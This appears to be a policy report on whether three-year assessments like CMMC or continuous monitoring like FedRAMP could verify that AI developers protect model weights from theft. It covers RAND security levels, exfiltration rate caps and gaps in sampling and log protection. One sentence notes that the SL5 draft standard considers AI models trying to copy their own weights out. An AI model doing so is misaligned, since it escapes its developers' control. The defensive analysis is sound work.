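# Point-in-Time Security Assessment and Continuous Monitoring: Which Could Verify That AI Model Weights Are Protected?

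## What would a certificate have to show about model weights?

Security certification means checking an organisation against a written list of safeguards and issuing a certificate stating that it meets them. Governments use it to decide which suppliers they can trust with sensitive material. The US Department of Defense runs a programme called CMMC for its contractors, and the US government runs one called FedRAMP for the cloud services it buys. Each safeguard, such as multifactor login or the review of logs, is called a control, and the person or body that does the checking is called the assessor.

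The same certification system could in principle cover AI developers, whose most valuable files are their model weights. Whether anyone should believe the certificate depends on what it claims and the evidence for it.

### What model weights are, and why a copy is hard to undo

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them, over a very large amount of computation, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model, provided they also have its architecture (the layout of its computation), which they may be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens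 (fragments of words). These prices are old by now, but the gap between them is the reason to steal weights, because a thief pays only to run the model.

A developer cannot cancel a copied set of weights the way it could cancel a stolen password, and because the original stays where it was, nothing looks missing. Developers also build many of a model's safeguards into the weights, and the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove these and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale.

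The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Presumably the later count excludes these because they were leaks, not thefts. Both counts are weak evidence of how often state attackers (governments or groups working for them) steal weights, since many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public.

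### How weights differ from documents

Model weights are easier to confine than documents or research know-how. Copies of a document sit in inboxes, on laptops and in printouts, and a reader can remember the gist. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, describes how research know-how is spread over code, messages and people's heads, and how some of it can leak in a single conversation. A developer can keep the weights in a few places, and a terabyte of numbers is too much for anyone to memorise. Most people who work with a model never need to read the weights file. They send the model inputs and receive outputs, so the developer can put a narrow software interface between staff and the weights.

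The size of model weights also helps the defender. In 2024, RAND put leading models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. If a model takes up two terabytes and hardware at the edge of the storage network caps outgoing data at one megabyte per second, copying the model out takes at least 23 days. With a cap of ten kilobytes per second, it takes more than six years. By comparison, ten thousand documents of 100 kilobytes each could be copied out in 17 minutes at the faster rate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) rests much of its design on such a cap, and states that it works only if the model is substantially larger than the outputs that must legitimately cross the boundary. Some of RAND's experts thought caps of this kind were incredibly useful and nearly free, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous for normal work.

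Weights are harder to protect because they are in constant use. A company can lock an archive of documents in a safe, but it earns money from weights only while servers are running them, and those servers need the weights in usable form. RAND distinguished five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service that customers reach online, and copies that run on another organisation's premises. Even "few copies" can therefore mean copies in several environments. A certificate that covered the storage system but not the serving machines would miss a large part of the problem, because a thief needs only one less secure copy, however well the others are protected.

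### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the scale that most discussion of weight security now uses. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It estimated how feasible each method was for five categories of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). A security level (SL1 to SL5) is the protection needed against the category with the same number.

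| Attacker category | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less money and skill but real access | SL3 |
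| OC4, standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

State attackers therefore occupy two rows, OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it willingly or under pressure, appear in OC3. That placement fits a disgruntled employee better than one whom a foreign service has bribed, blackmailed or planted, because the second has a state's money and patience as well as inside access.

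SL3 mainly reduces the number of ways an attacker can get in. The developer keeps weights in centrally managed storage and lets authorised staff reach them only through interfaces that make copying hard. People and software watch those interactions, and the security team frequently searches for signs that an intruder is already inside. An elite outside team that knows the system's design and code tests its defences by attacking it.

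At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software at the critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave and protects the monitoring logs, and where the technology allows, processors keep the weights shielded even during computation. Staff face occasional integrity tests, and the security team itself tries to steal the weights, by hand and with automated tools. RAND calls for four independent layers of security, up from two at SL3.

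SL5 requires eight layers of security. Outside production use, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, and everyone who enters is supervised. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. The experts agreed far less about these upper levels than about the lower ones. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's definition of SL5 reflects this doubt by describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations.

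This scale includes requirements from existing certification programmes, but each is one entry in a long list. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures of CMMC's highest level, and the SL4 benchmark includes compliance with FedRAMP's High standard. A developer with a FedRAMP High authorisation would have met one item on the SL4 list, and RAND cautioned that even the full lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

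### What has happened to the scale since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, made the first attempt to turn part of the scale into a standard. It wants leading AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief contributed. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026 as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of controls. The draft considers AI models that might try to copy themselves out, as well as human thieves, and is limited to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It covers ten of the catalogue's twenty families of controls but omits those on audit logs and on assessment and monitoring, so for now it is more useful for building an SL5 facility than for checking one.

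In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker categories, renamed the original levels "weight security levels" (WSL1 to WSL5), and added a parallel set for research know-how. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how, so "SL4" alone on a certificate is now ambiguous. In this report, SL1 to SL5 have their original meaning and refer to the protection of weights.

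The categories are somewhat dated. RAND measured attackers in people, months and dollars, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly dangerous. If so, ten people with good AI tools may soon do what the table assigns to a hundred, and a certificate against OC3 would give less assurance even if the defences stayed the same. Defensive designs have changed too. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility for running models and argues that developers could build it today from proven technology, provided they accept fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access.

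Companies have been more willing to use RAND's security-level terms than to commit to meeting the levels. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that version 3 of Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks names SL4 and makes a nonbinding recommendation that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its older commitments, including RAND-level security, make sense only if competitors match them.

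### Four claims a certificate might make

"This developer protects its weights" could mean at least four things: that the required controls exist, that they have kept working since the last check, that they would stop a named class of attacker, or that no theft has happened. These claims need different evidence, and a developer can satisfy one while failing another.

For one control, the logging of access to weight storage, RAND asks for an access log at SL1 (the lowest level), a record of all sensitive interactions at SL2, active monitoring at SL3, and tamper protection in hardware at SL4.

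An assessor shows that the control exists by reading the configuration, asking an administrator to open a weight file, and watching the entry appear in the log. This takes an afternoon and provides good evidence that the control was in place at that time.

The claim that logging has kept working since the assessment has to hold for every machine on every day. Somebody may have switched logging off during a repair, or added a storage cluster in the fourth month and never connected it. Such gradual departures from the system the assessor saw are called configuration drift. The evidence has to span the whole period: log entries numbered so that gaps show, a history of configuration changes, and regular test reads that should appear in the log. Checking a random sample of days would probably miss a short gap. If logging was off for three days in a year and the assessor examines ten days at random,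 the chance of hitting any of the three is about 8 per cent. Copying out a two-terabyte model in three days requires under eight megabytes per second, roughly the speed of an ordinary home connection.

Even a complete log helps stop an attacker only if someone reads it, recognises the theft and cuts the connection in time. An OC4 attacker may hold an administrator's credentials and edit the log, or may take the weights from the memory of a serving machine without touching the storage. Evidence of resistance to a named class of attacker therefore has to cover the whole system. It comes from adversarial tests, in which authorised attackers try to defeat the defences, and from arguments about design, such as the arithmetic of an outflow cap. Ten testers working for a month put in only ten person-months, compared with 1,200 for RAND's OC4 operation. A successful break-in would disprove the claim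 of resistance, but the claim would still be mostly an extrapolation if the testers failed.

A claim that model weights are protected also has to say which attackers it excludes. The forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the scope that Anthropic once set for its ASL-3 security standard. That scope included criminal groups, corporate spies and internal employees, but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who had persistent access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover the employees best placed to copy the weights. Anthropic disclosed this, but a certificate reading "protected against insiders" would have hidden it.

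The hardest of the four claims to establish is that no theft has happened. A clean log supports it only if the log is complete, unaltered, and covers every route to the weights. Better evidence would add a separate record of all data leaving the network, a search for traces of past intruders, and whatever intelligence agencies know about who possesses the model. Even then, an assessor could honestly say only where they searched and that they found nothing. The search also has to reach further back than for the other claims, to the day the weights first existed, because a developer that fixed its security in March cannot retrieve a copy stolen in January. This claim is also independent of the other three, since a careless developer may have avoided theft by luck.

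### How regimes gather evidence, and who gathers it

In a point-in-time assessment, an assessor examines whether controls are in place during a fixed period, usually days or weeks. CMMC's assessments, held every three years, work this way. The method is well suited to checking that controls exist, and an adversarial test during the visit can provide some evidence of how well they resist attack. For the months between assessments, the assessor relies on the organisation's records.

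Continuous monitoring is the repeated collection and review of security evidence between assessments, at a stated frequency. FedRAMP relies on it. Monitoring can count as continuous whether checks run every minute or every month, so a three-day gap in logging can fall between two monthly scans. Continuous monitoring is best suited to supporting the claim that controls have kept working.

Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about a security breach within a set time. Anthropic's policy framework (2026) counts the unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights (copying them out of the organisation) as a "critical safety incident". A report can reveal a theft, but the duty to report starts only when somebody notices it, so a lack of reports could mean either that no weights were stolen or that nobody noticed the theft.

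How often someone collects evidence is separate from who collects it and how sceptically, though people often take "continuous" to mean "stricter". A developer could, for example, send an authority an automatic message every minute confirming that logging is on. That makes more than half a million messages a year, all from a script that the developer's own staff wrote and that a dishonest administrator could leave running after switching the logging off. An outside tester might instead arrive unannounced once in three years, choose a server herself, read a weight file with her own tool and check whether the log recorded the read. Her result would be hard to fake, so the visit is much better at catching deception that is still going on that day, although the messages are much better at catching an honest mistake quickly.

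RAND's benchmarks require more independent reviews and more frequent checks as the security levels rise. Internal reviews suffice at SL1, external reviews become mandatory at SL2, and SL3 adds the elite outside team. Searches for existing intruders are "frequent" at SL3 and "ongoing" at SL4 for every device with access. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is looser. It includes tests of whether data can be smuggled out, but it lets the developer decide how often to run them and makes the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager responsible for accrediting its facilities. That arrangement might be enough against a foreign intelligence service, but it plainly would not be enough against an insider at the top of the company, a threat that Anthropic's recommendation to the industry includes.

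Hardware may make it easier to get evidence that is both frequent and independent. The same draft calls for AI accelerators, the chips that run the models, to measure their own software at start-up and sign the result with a key that the host computer cannot access. A remote party could then check a chip's configuration as often as it liked without relying on the operator. It would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a signed measurement of the chip's software would not reveal whether someone had copied the weights to a disk and taken it out of the building.

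## How does a three-year assessment work, and what does it establish?

The US Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) so that it would no longer have to take contractors' word about their security. Since 2017, contractors have had to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), meaning sensitive but unclassified government information such as the drawings for an aircraft part. They mostly reported their own compliance, and few outsiders checked. A 2019 audit by the Pentagon inspector general found contractors falling short. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 review in which the inspector general found all ten of the research contractors it examined in violation.

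The Department of Defense announced CMMC in 2019 and then rewrote it after complaints about cost and complexity. The final rule has three levels (Department of Defense, 2024).

| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, which is less sensitive than CUI | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The contractor or an outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
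| 3 | CUI in high-priority programmes | The same 110, plus 24 more | An outside assessor for the 110 and government staff for the 24, every three years |

### One contractor's route through Level 2

Suppose a company makes aircraft parts from Air Force drawings, and its next contract requires a Level 2 assessment by an outside assessor. The contracting officer cannot award the contract until the company has a passing result on file.

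The company first decides which of its machines the assessment covers, a step called scoping. Any machine that stores or handles the drawings is assessed against all 110 requirements. Security equipment, such as the server that collects logs, is assessed against the requirements relevant to it. Machines that could handle the drawings, but which company policy keeps away from them, are checked less closely, and the assessor mainly reads how the company documents and manages these machines. Machines that are physically or logically cut off from the drawings are out of scope.

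A company can therefore make its assessment cheaper by moving the drawings onto fewer machines, which is also good security. The weak point is the lighter category, which at an AI developer would include a researcher's workstation that could load a copy of the weights but is forbidden to by a written policy. An assessor who accepted that policy could examine the official weight storage thoroughly without ever checking the workstation, which a thief would prefer to target.

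The 110 requirements come from NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, a standard from the US government's standards agency, and cover areas such as access, logging, staff training and physical entry. The company describes how it meets each one in a system security plan, then chooses and pays an accredited assessor from an online marketplace. CSIS reports that the department estimates the fee at roughly $31,000 for a small company. An assessor who depends on customers for income has some reason to be lenient, although losing accreditation would cost far more than losing one customer.

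The assessor gathers evidence by examining documents and technical records, interviewing staff, and testing safeguards by running them. NIST's assessment guide splits the 110 requirements into 320 objectives, and a requirement counts as met only if the company satisfies all of its objectives. The basic logging requirement has six objectives. The company must specify which events it logs, define what each entry contains, and set how long it keeps the entries. The assessor then confirms that the system creates the entries, that they contain what the company specified, and that the company keeps them for the set period.

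Half of these objectives concern choices the company makes itself. An assessor might question an AI developer's list of events if it left out reads of a weight file, but the requirement does not name any event that the list must include. Much of a Level 2 assessment consists of checking that the company follows its own plan.

Assessors also work from samples, since they cannot inspect every machine or interview every employee. Sampling is good at finding systematic failures but poor at finding a single exception. Suppose the company has 60 servers and one has stopped sending logs. An assessor who picks six servers at random has a 10 per cent chance of picking the faulty one. If a faulty template affected all 60, the assessor would find the fault on the first server checked.

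### Scoring, and the 180 days

According to McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*, a law firm's guide, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met. The possible deductions total 313, so a company that met none of the requirements would score −203.

A score of 110 earns final status. The minimum for a conditional status is 80 per cent, or 88 points, and the company must list every gap in a plan and close it within 180 days. Only certain gaps may go on that plan. With an exception for some encryption shortfalls, each must be worth a single point, and the rule excludes a few of those too. The results can look odd:

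| What the assessor finds missing | Points lost | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert when logging fails, protection of logs against tampering, automatic screen locks | 3 | 107 | Conditional status |
| 22 deferrable requirements worth one point each | 22 | 88 | Conditional status |
| Ongoing monitoring of the company's own controls | 5 | 105 | No status |

A company with one serious gap fails with a score of 105, while a company with 22 small gaps passes with 88. This is defensible because it stops companies from making up for a missing essential with many minor safeguards. The point values suit some threats better than others. Keeping logs is worth five points, but stopping people from altering them is worth only one, which is low for anyone worried about insiders. A company could therefore win a contract and hold conditional status for up to six months while an administrator could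 still edit the record of his own actions.

If the company in the third row can show within ten business days of the visit that it meets the requirement, the assessor can change the finding. A company with gaps on the plan needs another assessment, covering only those gaps, before the 180 days run out. Otherwise its conditional status expires, and the department can use its ordinary contract remedies. A company that closes its gaps receives a final status that lasts three years from the date of the conditional one, so the time spent on repairs counts toward the three years.

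*CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a section of the regulation, calls the score a measurement of "implementation status". A final Level 2 certificate is good evidence that the required controls existed, within the boundary the company drew, when the assessor visited. It provides almost no evidence of whether those controls would stop a capable attacker. An assessor testing multifactor login checks that the system asks for the extra proof of identity but does not try to bypass it, and none of the 110 requirements obliges the company to hire someone to try.

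### Level 3 and the government's assessors

Level 3 comes closer to addressing the attackers who matter most for model weights. According to DoD CIO's *CMMC Alignment to NIST Standards*, the level's 24 extra requirements target advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and often state-backed groups that stay hidden in a network for long periods. The requirements come from a companion standard, NIST SP 800-172. The company must staff a security operations centre around the clock, search its network for intruders who may already be inside, and use automated tools to find misconfigured or unauthorised equipment. It must also run a penetration test, a kind of adversarial test, at least once a year. RAND included these measures in its SL3 benchmark.

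A company can apply for Level 3 only after an outside assessor has given it final Level 2 status for the same systems. Level 3 also removes most of the lighter treatment in scoping, so a machine that could hold the protected information is treated as though it does. Each of the 24 requirements is worth one point, and a company needs at least 20 points for conditional status. It cannot defer certain requirements, including the security operations centre.

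The assessors come from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), a Defense Department unit. The company neither chooses nor pays them, so they have no commercial reason to be lenient. The unit is small for the job and had assessed 357 organisations by the time of the 2024 rule, including the department's largest contractors. It typically schedules visits three to six months ahead, though it can move faster for a priority. Companies can use those months to collect their records, but dishonest ones can also use them to clean up before the visit.

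Even at this level, the government gets most of its evidence from adversarial testing second-hand. The company arranges the annual penetration test, and the assessors check that it took place and what the company did about the findings. A strong test by a good team would be real evidence that the system can resist attack, but a weak test with half the network off limits could produce similar paperwork. The assessors would need enough skill to notice the difference.

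### What the company owes between visits

A company's security duties under CMMC are continuous, even though the outside assessment happens only once every three years. Critics of the three-year cycle sometimes confuse the two. NIST SP 800-171 requires the company to monitor its controls continuously, to watch traffic entering and leaving its network for signs of attack, and to reassess its controls periodically. A separate contract clause requires it to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. If the company switches off its logging in the fourth month and leaves it off, it is in breach from then on, although nobody outside may find out until the thirty-sixth month.

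CMMC protects fairly well one set of the company records that a returning assessor has to rely on. The company must keep the evidence from its assessment for six years, along with a hash of each file, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the contents. An investigator could use the hash to show that someone altered a file after the assessment, but not that the file was truthful to begin with. The government also does not receive a stream of new evidence during the three years.

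A significant change to the boundary, such as a merger or a major network expansion, requires a new assessment before the three years are up, but adding machines inside the existing boundary according to the existing plan does not. That distinction is workable for a parts maker, but an AI developer may add thousands of servers between one model and the next. Someone at the developer would have to decide whether a new cluster significantly changed the boundary or only added machines inside it. The department also reserves the right to send its own assessors, and a contract clause requires the company to give them full access to its facilities, systems and staff.

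### The annual signature and the False Claims Act

The main link between one assessment and the next is the affirmation, which a senior official of the assessed company signs after each assessment and then every year. It states that the company "has implemented and will maintain implementation of all applicable CMMC security requirements", according to the regulation's wording as reproduced by Ignyte, a compliance-software company. If nobody signs, the assessed company's CMMC status lapses.

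The signature carries legal risk because the False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an official who signs without checking can still be liable. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers.

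In 2025 the defence contractor MORSE Corp agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's suit over its reported security score. The company had reported a score of 104 against NIST SP 800-171 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told it that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, by the security consultancy Hive Systems, points out that liability in such cases comes from the false statement, whether or not anyone ever breaks in.

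MORSE's score was a self-assessment from before CMMC took effect, but the same law applies to a CMMC affirmation. The case supports both sides of the argument over self-reporting. MORSE overstated its score by 246 points, and the error stayed on file for more than two years, which is a good argument for sending an assessor. But a whistleblower exposed the company, and an insider who sees the systems every day can notice things a visiting assessor would miss.

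The threat to AI developers would be weaker than it first appears. The act covers claims for government money, so it would not apply to a developer's promise to the public or to a regulator unless a federal contract or payment depended on that promise. Damages are also based on the government's loss, which may be small compared with the value of the weights. A certificate meant to cover a developer's whole business would need some other penalty for lying.

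The wording is also open to objection because the official must promise that the company "will maintain" its controls for a year. She cannot know that every control will survive as employees leave, suppliers change their software and attackers discover new weaknesses, and she could face a fraud investigation if one fails. The department kept this wording in its final rule. The rule's stated purpose is to confirm that a contractor has put the safeguards in place and "is maintaining that status" throughout the contract, and a statement limited to the day of signing could not confirm that the safeguards are maintained.

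That answer holds up reasonably well if the promise is an undertaking, like a tenant's promise to keep a flat in good repair, which doesn't guarantee that no pipe will burst. Under the False Claims Act, an official who signs honestly has not committed fraud just because a logging server fails in month seven, but is in serious legal trouble if they sign again the next year knowing that nobody has repaired it. The objection is stronger when someone treats the affirmation as evidence. Signing it gives the company a reason to keep checking its systems, but the official may have seen no more of them than the assessor did.

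### The suspension of July 2026

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and let contractors meet the new requirements by assessing themselves. Phase II, due a year later, would have required many contractors that handle CUI to pass an outside assessment before they could compete for contracts. Level 3 reviews would have followed in November 2027, and full coverage a year after that.

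On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase II and the later milestones. According to *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the department told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside Level 2 assessments and for Level 3 from current solicitations and existing contracts. It also set up a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days.

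During the pause, contractors must still meet NIST SP 800-171 and the related contract clauses, according to George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026). They must still assess themselves, and the government still assesses a selected few. Ramish and Prince (2026) argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the pause may even increase contractors' legal exposure, because their own statements now face more scrutiny without an outside assessor's findings alongside them.

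Officials gave cost as the main reason for the suspension. The head of the Small Business Administration called CMMC an "untenable barrier", and SBA (2026) described it as one of the most burdensome regulatory issues small manufacturers raise. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wrote in the suspension memo that the programme was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly.

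The published figures suggest that the assessor's fee is only a small part of that cost. The department estimated that a small company's first outside assessment and affirmation would cost about $102,000, including the $31,000 fee, with most of the rest spent on preparation and staff time. It left out the cost of installing the safeguards, reasoning that contractors should have had them since 2017. The SBA estimates that total costs can reach about $594,000. The two agencies made different assumptions, so the comparison is rough, but the fee is about 5 per cent of the larger figure. Cancelling the assessment saves a company the fee and the preparation, but it should not save the cost of installing safeguards, which are still required, unless the company had not intended to install them.

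The shortage of assessors was a more practical problem. The 2024 rule estimated that 8,350 medium and large companies would need outside Level 2 assessments, a figure that leaves out small companies. It forecast 135 assessments in the first year, rising to 4,452 in the fourth. CSIS counts 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. At the fourth-year rate, those organisations would each have to complete an average of 48 assessments a year, or almost one a week. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported experts' view in May that the programme needed thousands of assessors and had around 100. The second number presumably refers to organisations.

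GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the department had not documented what it would do if the private sector could not supply enough assessments. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO answered that waivers would not fix the shortage and could undermine the programme if used often. AI need not face the same shortage, because only a handful of leading developers would need certificates. Certifying them would take far fewer assessors, though each would have to know much more about how state attackers work.

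### The argument over point-in-time checks

Davies later made a broader case against CMMC at a security conference in September, as reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). She argued that compliance is "a point-in-time check of where are you right now", while security is dynamic and has to keep pace with the threat. She also complained that CMMC focuses on data and does nothing to make a production line resilient to attack.

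Her description of the method is fair, but it is a poor justification for the suspension. The Level 2 self-assessment that remains in force also takes place every three years, so for most contractors the suspension kept the interval that Davies criticised and removed the independent assessor. The department seems aware that self-assessment has limits too. It asked industry whether companies' self-assessments had improved their security or were "performed only for compliance purposes", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which reproduced the questions.

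Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department who led CMMC's early development, defended the programme in August. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026) argued that the programme needs improvement but that this is the wrong moment to loosen the standard. An outside check can be useful without being continuous. A visit every three years would probably have caught a company that claimed a score of 104 and deserved −142, because a gap that large means dozens of safeguards are missing, and an assessor would notice a missing safeguard almost anywhere she looked.

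The department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. Davies told the September conference that more than half of the respondents favoured pausing and reforming the programme. She acknowledged that assessors had asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and said the department still had to resolve this.

In October the trade outlet Federal News Network reported that the responses did not support the stated reasons for the pause. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarises that reporting, which drew on internal department summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation, and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some named the cost of outside assessors, but as one expense among several. These responses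 are compatible with Davies's count, since a company can welcome a pause while most of its costs come from the underlying standard, but they weaken the claim that outside assessment made the programme unaffordable.

Federal News Network's follow-up article, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), described short- and medium-term steps that the task force had outlined. According to Hive Systems, these include clearer marking of CUI, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, new deadlines for closing some gaps, and a move to Revision 3 of the NIST standard. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form. The department had announced no decision on any of these by early December 2026. None of the listed steps would replace the three-year check with the continuous one that Davies wants.

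## How continuous is FedRAMP's continuous monitoring?

The US government already certifies cloud services on the continuous model that Davies prefers. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an outside assessor examines a service in depth, and many agencies rely on the result. The provider then keeps supplying evidence for as long as agencies use the service.

FedRAMP's monitoring playbook (2025) bases continuous monitoring on NIST SP 800-137, a 2011 guide from the standards agency whose requirements CMMC uses. Under the guide, organisations should check each control as often as their risk decisions require. Settings that change daily on a critical server need frequent checks, while the fence around a minor office may need one a year. A yearly check can therefore count as "continuous" under the guide, which does not equate the term with "real time".

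FedRAMP has two paths to certification. The older one, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue. The newer one, 20x, relies mainly on automated checks. Since June 2026, a single rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, has covered both. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the rulebook also renamed the required security levels. Low became Class B, Moderate became Class C, and High, which RAND's SL4 benchmark includes, became Class D. Class A is a first step for providers that plan to reach a higher class.

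### A year on the Rev5 path

A provider on the Rev5 path first writes a security plan describing how it meets each control for its class. An independent assessor tests the controls and reports what remains unfixed. A federal agency then decides whether it can accept the remaining risk and, if so, signs an authorisation to operate. Other agencies can reuse the assessment, but each signs its own authorisation and is responsible for monitoring the service itself rather than relying on the first agency to do it.

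After that, the provider scans its operating systems, web applications and databases every month. A vulnerability scanner compares the software on a machine with a list of publicly known flaws and reports the matches. At the two higher levels, the scanner must log in with full privileges wherever possible, because a scan from outside misses much of what a machine contains. The provider also uses automated tools to update its inventory every month, since a machine missing from the inventory would not be scanned.

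An agency may let the provider scan a sample if many machines are copies of one standard image. FedRAMP treats 1,000 servers built from the same image as a single item, and the provider picks machines to scan at random each month. Because a sample could miss a server that someone altered by hand, FedRAMP requires the provider to have a way to show that the copies are still identical, and to test it once a year.

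The provider records each distinct flaw, and its plan for fixing it, in a running list of open weaknesses called the plan of action and milestones. Every month, the provider uploads this list and the inventory to a secure repository, and agency officials review them. The officials receive the raw scan files only if their agreement with the provider requires it. A provider with several agency customers also holds a joint monthly meeting that focuses on overdue items and on weaknesses it wants permission to leave open.

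The playbook suggests that an agency request an explanation when a provider has five or more high-impact weaknesses that are over 30 days old, and a formal corrective action plan when they reach 60 days. For ten or more moderate-impact weaknesses, the thresholds are 90 and 120 days. The agency can then suspend its authorisation and finally revoke it. Agencies choose which triggers to adopt, and some of the triggers are lenient. For example, a provider with four high-impact weaknesses, each a year old, would not reach the first trigger. If a provider deliberately manipulates its scans, the suggested minimum response is a corrective action plan, the same as for delivering the yearly assessment late.

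Routine changes to the system, such as patching software or adding servers to meet demand, need no approval. Bigger changes, such as swapping one database product for another or moving customers' data to a new data centre, require an analysis of the security impact, the agency's approval of a test plan, and tests by an assessor afterwards. This procedure is clearer than CMMC's rule on significant changes. An AI developer could add a thousand identical servers without approval, but the new machines would enter the next month's inventory and scans. The 2026 rules relax the procedure for bigger changes, and FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) describes a shift from asking permission to giving notice.

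Once a year the assessor returns to test a subset of the controls. The subset includes a core list that FedRAMP sets, any controls that the year's changes affected, and any that would otherwise go more than three years without a test. Under Rev5, some controls are therefore tested only once every three years, the same interval as CMMC's.

The choice of core controls matters a good deal for model weights. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) currently lists event logging and multifactor login as core controls for Classes B to D. It adds red-team exercises for Classes C and D, and insider-threat handling only for Class D. No class's list includes the control that protects logs from tampering, so an assessor can go up to three years without testing it. CMMC gives the same safeguard a single point. FedRAMP recommends testing every control every year but does not require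 it.

### Why the monthly scan is on its way out

In June 2026, FedRAMP called the monthly scanning that most Rev5 services used "insufficient" (FedRAMP, 2026). Six days earlier, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had ordered federal agencies to fix weaknesses according to how exposed they are and whether attackers already exploit them. A provider that scans once a month and fixes weaknesses in order of severity cannot give agencies the assurance they need to comply with that order.

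FedRAMP brought forward the deadline for complying with its new vulnerability rules from June 2027 to 7 December 2026 for both paths. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, when FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification of any that still do not comply. On 10 November 2026, FedRAMP (2026) announced that it would use an upcoming test of providers' emergency inboxes to ask about their progress, so it presumably had no full count of the providers that were ready less than a month before the deadline.

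FedRAMP is also closing the Rev5 path. It will accept no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027, and existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

### What 20x asks for instead

A Key Security Indicator, the basic unit of 20x, describes a result that the provider must demonstrate, such as restricting network traffic or logging changes to its systems, whereas a traditional control specifies which safeguard the provider must have. The May 2026 preview of the rules cut the number of indicators from 60 to 46, mostly by moving administrative duties into the ordinary rules. More than 150 of these ordinary rules also apply.

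The provider decides how to achieve each result and how to measure it. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* describes the programme as "intentionally vague" about the activities it expects, because cloud services differ so much. In most cases, FedRAMP sets no specific numbers.

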